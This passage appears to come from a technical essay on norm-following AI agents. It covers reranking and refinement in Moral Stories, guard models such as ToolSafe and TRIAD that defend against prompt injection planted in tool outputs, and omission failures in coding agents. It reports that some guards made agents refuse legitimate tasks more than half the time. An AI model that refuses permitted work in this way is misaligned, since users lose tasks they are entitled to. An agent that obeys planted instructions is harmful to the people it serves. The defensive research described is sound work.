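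For the household robot with a stained floor, the limit of 0.10 would rule out the bleach, provided the model accurately reported its probability of suggesting it. The prompt is therefore attractive after a failure, when the most likely actions have just been rejected. But an unusual action isn't necessarily a kind one, so p could also fall. Zhang and colleagues tested stories, jokes, simulated dialogues, factual questions and synthetic training data, but not agents' actions.

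The stated probabilities may also add little, and the benefit of Verbalized Sampling probably comes mostly from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list all the answers to a question. With a limit of 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 84.3% of the possible answers when it had to state probabilities and 89.8% when it didn't. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 89.8% with them and 88.6% without. *Sample What You Say* (2026) adds that most tests of Verbalized Sampling used distributions the model already held.

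*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes another method, from earlier work, that uses two model calls. The model first samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes it out at the normal temperature. The high temperature varies what the answer is about without garbling its sentences. A norm-based reranker could score the plans so that the model writes out only those that pass, which would avoid some of the second calls.

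### Rewriting a candidate from its predicted consequence

In Moral Stories, Emelin and colleagues tested both reranking and a form of rewriting, and had people judge the results. They trained a generator, BART, to write an action from a norm, a situation and a person's intention. They asked it for actions that follow the norm and, separately, for actions that break it. The norms in the test stories were unlike those in the training stories.

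The *ranking* method was best-of-N selection using only the norm score. The generator drew ten actions with nucleus sampling (p = 0.9). A RoBERTa classifier then scored each action given the norm, the situation and the intention, and the software kept the one with the highest probability of being the requested kind.

*Abductive refinement* started with the action that ranked highest. A second model sampled ten consequences of that action, and another classifier picked the most plausible one. A third generator, with this consequence added to its input, then sampled ten new actions, and a classifier that also received the consequence picked the best one. The method needs 30 samples and 30 scores per case, compared with ten of each for ranking.

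Three crowdworkers rated each result for 200 randomly chosen cases. They judged whether the action was coherent, achieved the person's intention, and followed or broke the norm as requested.

| Method | Draws | Achieves the intention | Fits the norm, all cases | Fits the norm, norm-following actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| One sample, given the crowdworker's consequence | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
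| Ranking | 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Abductive refinement | 30 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Across all cases, ranking reduced failures from 34% to 17%, and refinement reduced them further to 11%. The actions still achieved the person's intention about as often as before. The last column is the relevant one for an agent, because people don't want a robot to break norms on request.

Of the actions that ranking chose, 14% didn't follow the norm. If each draw had a 69% chance of following the norm in every case, all ten draws would fail in fewer than one case in 100,000. Either the generator kept failing in the same cases, or the classifier picked a bad action when a good one was available. Raters may also have disagreed about some good actions.

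Refinement's lead over ranking is modest, about 12 of the 200 cases. Refinement had both the predicted consequence and three times as many draws, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Emelin and colleagues set the number of draws to ten throughout, so they did not compare refinement with the best of 30 ordinary samples. The second row of the table is better evidence that consequences help. With one draw and no reranking, adding the crowdworker's consequence raised the share of norm-following actions from 0.69 to 0.78, so it raised p.

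In one published example, James wants to tire out his border collie, and the norm is to keep pets on a leash. In the single sample, James took the dog on long walks without a leash. The top-ranked action was a short daily walk, also without a leash, which wouldn't tire the dog out. After refinement, James bought a leash and used it on a long walk.

The classifier may have had nothing good to choose because none of the ten actions mentioned a leash. The paper doesn't show the other nine, though, so one of them may have included a leash and received a lower score. "Leash" is also misspelled as "leech" in this story's norm, and one of the generated actions has James put the dog on a leech. The misspelling may have made the model less likely to generate the right action.

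In another story, Stacy has food left over from a party, and the norm is to be kind to the less fortunate. In the single sample, she puts out a plate of leftovers and asks the guest to bring donations. Ranking chose an action in which she offers the food to a food bank. Ranking was enough here because the ten samples included a good action.

Emelin and colleagues also tried rewriting a single draft, though only for consequences. The model wrote one consequence, a classifier labelled it plausible or implausible, and another model rewrote it using the label. Raters found 80% of the rewritten consequences plausible, against 77% for a single sample and 84% for the top-ranked of ten samples. The researchers suggest that one draft allows too little exploration and that the rewriting model may not have made full use of the label. Rewriting took much less computation than ranking because it needed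 only two generated texts and one label.

### Returning the objection to the agent

A norm model that can explain its score gives the generator more information than a label alone. Several recent systems return the explanation to the agent and let it propose another action. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from studies of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in something the agent reads, such as a tool's output.

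*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before the agent makes it. The paper compares stopping the task after a warning with returning the guard's analysis to the agent. The table gives the results for a GPT-4o-based agent on two sets of tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). The ASB results cover only attacks planted in tool outputs.

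| Response to a warning | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | User tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, ASB | User tasks completed, ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Stop the task | 1.0% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Return the analysis | 1.2% | 42.8% | 6.2% | 49.0% |

Stopping the task and returning the analysis both blocked nearly all attacks. Returning the analysis doubled the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo but made little difference on ASB. The version that stopped the task also had an extra filter on its inputs, so the response was not the only difference between the two versions.

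The content of the message also mattered. In a test with a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Task completion was 52.3%, 52.5% and 58.1%, respectively. Like the rewriting model in Moral Stories, the agent benefited less from a label alone.

Mou and colleagues also found that the analysis made the agent's next words less predictable at risky steps, which they interpret as a sign that the agent explores alternatives. Less predictable output makes the draws more varied. The additional options aren't necessarily acceptable, although the drop in successful attacks suggests that many were.

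False alarms can cancel the benefit, because an agent that keeps receiving objections to harmless actions will eventually abandon a correct one. Mou and colleagues repeated the experiment with another guard model, which caught 97% of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo records but classified only 61% of all steps correctly. With this guard, the Qwen agent completed 26.4% of its AgentDojo tasks, compared with 42.6% without a guard.

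Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, got much worse results when they tested ToolSafe themselves. With an agent based on Kimi 2.5 and attacks planted in tool outputs, ToolSafe cut successful attacks from 60.2% to 2.9%, but completed tasks fell from 57.7% to 10.1% and the agent refused in 41% of cases. ToolSafe competes with their own system, and they used different agents and changed the benchmark settings, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. But the benefit of returning an objection clearly depends on the agent that receives it.

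In Sun and colleagues' system, TRIAD, the guard chooses between *proceed*, *update* and *refuse*. "Update" means the task is legitimate but the plan needs to change, and the guard writes feedback on how to change it. They trained the guard, a 9-billion-parameter model called Tri-Guard, on feedback written by GPT-5.4. The table gives averages over four agents and two types of prompt injection.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Refusals |
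|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| The same model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

A developer who looked only at harm would have chosen the untrained guard because it allowed the fewest attacks, but with that guard the agent refused more than half of the time. Training the guard nearly doubled the successful attacks but raised task completion from 26.4% to 68.6%.

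The procedure also takes less compute than a large candidate set. Tri-Guard sent plans back for revision 1,885 times, and in 93.4% of these cases its verdict on the next plan was to proceed or refuse. The software allows at most three attempts. In the 2.5% of cases that reached this limit, the agent stopped without carrying out the plan. Each revision takes one generator call and one guard call, though both models have to process the agent's history again.

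In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate computers blocks actions it judges unsafe or unrelated to the task and gives a brief reason, and the agent revises its action from the same screen state. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests robot planners by checking whether the action after a warning is the one that removes the hazard. This is stricter than counting blocked actions, because a robot can respond to a warning with another action that leaves the hazard in place.

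Prompt injection is a favourable case for all of these methods because the user's task provides an acceptable alternative, so the agent only has to drop the planted instruction. But a robot about to vacuum next to a sleeping man needs an objection that helps it find something different to do. In the NormAct experiment, planners followed the norm much more often when the prompt stated the exact rule, which gives some reason for optimism. An objection that names the broken norm provides the same information, but only when the norm model detects the violation.

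### Changing the generator

Steering the generator during decoding, as Grounded Decoding does, also raises p, but the agent still produces a command even if every option is bad. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Retraining the generator, as in GALAD, raises p before the agent meets the situation. It adds no calls at the moment of decision but can't help with a candidate set that has just failed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions, the restored models gave the most varied answers in all three model families while staying accurate, and asking for answers with probabilities also worked on the restored models. Restoring layers might bring back options that post-training made rare, including harmful ones, since developers use post-training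 to teach models to avoid harm.

### Doing nothing

If the agent can't find an acceptable action, developers can have it do nothing, which takes no model calls. They can also add this *null action* to every candidate set. SayCan's "done" serves a similar purpose.

Norm models nearly always rate doing nothing as acceptable. Their training examples describe things people did, and a classifier trained on ETHICS learns to flag only what is clearly wrong. "I wait." describes nothing objectionable, so it passes any reasonable threshold. This makes the null action a dependable fallback but, as in the household example, a poor candidate for best-of-N. Including it in every candidate set also hides coverage failures, because the software never records an empty set when one action always passes. Developers should therefore count how often the agent falls back on waiting.

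Waiting helps if the situation changes by itself. The robot can vacuum after the father wakes up, so waiting raises p. If nothing changes, the next step starts from the same description and the generator proposes much the same actions. With beam search and a fixed norm model, the agent may be stuck permanently. With random draws, waiting and retrying is the same as redrawing more slowly, and the filter's errors accumulate in the same way.

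A better rule compares waiting with acting. The value formula from the household example was n × t − (1 − n) × h, where t is the task score, n the norm score and h the cost of a violation. If waiting makes no progress and breaks no norm, its value is 0, and a candidate is worth carrying out when

n > h / (t + h)

With h = 0.5, vacuuming (t = 0.80) needs a norm score above 0.38 and has only 0.30. Sweeping quietly (t = 0.15) needs a score above 0.77 and has 0.90, so the robot sweeps. Less useful actions need a higher norm score, which is sensible because there is less to gain from taking the risk.

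The formula has to change when waiting is wrong. Suppose the father has collapsed and the norm model gives waiting a score of 0.05. Waiting then has a value of −0.475. Even shouting for the owner is better, with a value of −0.30 from a norm score of 0.40 and no task score. As before, this works only if the norm model has information about the father's condition.

### When inaction breaks a norm

Moral Stories contains several cases where the wrong choice looks harmless. In one, James cuddles his vomiting puppy and gives it water but doesn't take it to the vet, and that night it starts having seizures. In another, Joe sits at home looking at old photographs of his father during his father's funeral. A classifier given only "Joe sits at home looking at old photographs" would have no basis for flagging the action.

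*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common such omissions are among agents that write code for real software projects. The study used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the causes of security failures in runs whose code worked. With GLM-5.3, the agent left a required act undone in 56.9% of runs and did something forbidden in 30.0%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but no check that rejects expired sessions, so an old session could still give access.

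These are security failures, and a language model assigned their causes, so the percentages don't apply to social norms. But they show that a filter on actions would have missed many of the failures even if it had recognized every forbidden act.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether models notice missing acts. Two engineers checked 240 records of agents' work, half of which had at least one required act undone. Among the 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the missing acts, 49.0%. The three models built as guards found at most 5.6%, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, reported nothing missing in any record. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.5%.

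They also gave such findings to an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B when it first tried to finish a task. The agent attempted 186 tasks.

| Message when the agent tries to finish | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| General reminder to recheck safety | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Missing acts found by Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Missing acts found by the trained model | 26.9% | 15.1% |

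The trained model's messages more than doubled the share of secure solutions and hardly affected whether the code worked. Of the 39 solutions that worked but were insecure, 16 became secure. The general reminder helped much less, which matches the finding that specific feedback helps more.

Stopping halfway can leave a required act undone, which matters when choosing a fallback. One of the synthetic tasks has an agent decrypt customers' invoices into a temporary file, which it must delete afterwards because later jobs on the same machine could read it. An agent that halts when its next candidates all fail the norm check would leave the file there. A household robot that stops while filling a bucket leaves the tap running. Developers could make the fallback a short routine that first cleans up and then asks a person for help, but the software would need to identify what to clean up. The five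 existing models that Feng and colleagues examined more closely found 42.8% of missing acts when the earliest one arose at most four actions before the end, but 25.5% when it arose more than sixteen actions before the end.
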